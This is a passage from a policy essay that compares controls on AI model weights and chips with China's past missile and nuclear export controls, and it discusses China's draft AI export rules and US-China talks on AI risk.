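AI model weights differ from missiles most in how easily they can be copied. China reportedly delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, and that delivery gave Pakistan only those 34 and gave other countries none. A published model can reach every country within hours, and the developer cannot recall it. American sanctions on China usually came after a transfer and aimed to prevent the next one. The United States took eight years to make its most serious finding about the M-11. If a penalty for publishing a model took that long, it would be nearly useless, because users would have had the weights for years and a newer model would probably have replaced the published one.

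A country that copies a large Chinese model still needs a lot of computing power to run it for many users, and more to train a better one. With few chips, it would have a useful model but not DeepSeek's capacity to do either. Chips are physical goods that a government can count and license, so the nuclear and missile precedents apply better to them than to model weights.

Detecting the spread of AI also differs from detecting missile transfers. The arguments over the M-11 were about what was inside crates that no satellite could see through. Anyone can see that a Chinese company has posted a model on a public website, but a company could also hand over weights privately, on a small storage device or through an encrypted connection, and leave almost nothing for outsiders to find. Compliance with an agreement would therefore be easy to check for public releases but very hard to check for secret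 transfers.

There is also no agreed list of what to control in AI. When China began to regulate nuclear and missile exports, other governments had already drawn up the NSG and MTCR lists, and China could copy nearly all of their contents. The MTCR's 500 kg threshold was based on the likely weight of a first nuclear warhead. Nobody has found an equally stable measure of when an AI model becomes dangerous.

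The Chinese draft shows how difficult this is. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft's main targets as the highest-ranked general-purpose models and advanced agents. A ranking measures a model against its competitors, so a model could drop out of the controlled group without becoming less capable. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect China's lead, but a model that helps people break into power stations remains dangerous even after a better one exists.

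China is also a target of export controls in AI, more so than it was in the 1990s. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and Reuters reports that this has helped American companies stay ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the restrictions. According to Tao, shortly before a November 2026 conference in Wuzhen, the US government also ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Beijing could easily conclude that an American request to limit open-weight releases was an attempt to protect American companies, much as it saw the MTCR as a cartel of established exporters.

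A similar trade would be harder today. In the 1990s Washington could offer satellite launches and reactors, which American companies were eager to sell and which did little to threaten American leadership. The obvious equivalent now is access to advanced chips. Nvidia and other chip companies might lobby for such a deal, as Hughes did for satellites, but Washington would be giving up one of its main advantages in return for a promise it could only partly check.

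One difference between missiles and AI favours an agreement. Missiles in Pakistan threatened India, so China had little reason of its own to withhold them. An AI model that makes hacking easy could help criminals attack Chinese hospitals and banks. Reuters reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model have worried Beijing for this reason, although they have also prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. China's behaviour over North Korea suggests that it takes the spread of weapons more seriously when the danger is close to home.

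### Talks with the United States

China and the United States have begun to discuss AI risks but have not announced any limits on releasing or exporting models. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. In November, the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said the dialogue was due to meet in Shenzhen and would deal with "superintelligence" and involve sharing methods for testing AI.

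*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for the United States and China to develop a "habit of talking". The earlier cases give this some support. A trusted channel might have settled the dispute over the Yinhe sooner. In 1998, China stopped a proposed sale of chemicals to Iran after American officials raised it.

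Talks achieved much less when China had no strong wish to act, as with most of the missile cases that Washington raised in 2022. By analogy, a channel for discussing AI incidents could help both governments handle a runaway AI agent or a cyberattack that neither ordered. It seems much less likely to get China to block a popular model only because American officials consider it dangerous.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US-China talks on AI should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. This is the right stage to regulate open-weight models, since nobody can enforce much after release. China already has some of the necessary procedures, because its companies must register listed technology before exporting it. If both governments required similar tests, China could present them as a common standard rather than as a concession to Washington.

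Sceptics can answer that China's rules have usually looked better than its enforcement of them. Van Diepen's argument that long neglect amounts to a choice would apply sooner to AI than it did to missiles. Beijing could claim for years that it did not know what its small traders were selling. Under the new system, companies must tell the ministry about every listed export in advance, so China could not claim ignorance if a registered model later turned out to be dangerous.

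The 1997 bargain over Iran covered named projects and a few state companies, which suggests that a similarly specific promise about AI would have the best chance of working. The nearest equivalent, again by inference, would be a promise that a handful of named laboratories will not publish the weights of models that pass an agreed test of dangerous ability, such as attacking infrastructure without human help. Anyone could see whether a laboratory had broken it. A general promise to prevent the "improper diffusion" of AI would be more like the early missile pledges, which the two governments interpreted differently for years.

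China would need something in return even for the narrow promise. It would probably expect American companies to follow the same rule, and it might ask for chips. It would also have to accept losing foreign users to any developer outside the agreement. Beijing has not yet publicly refused an open-source release under the October rules, and a refusal on safety grounds would be better evidence of its intentions than another statement about diffusion. Outsiders might never hear of such a refusal, since China did not publish its refusals of missile licences either.
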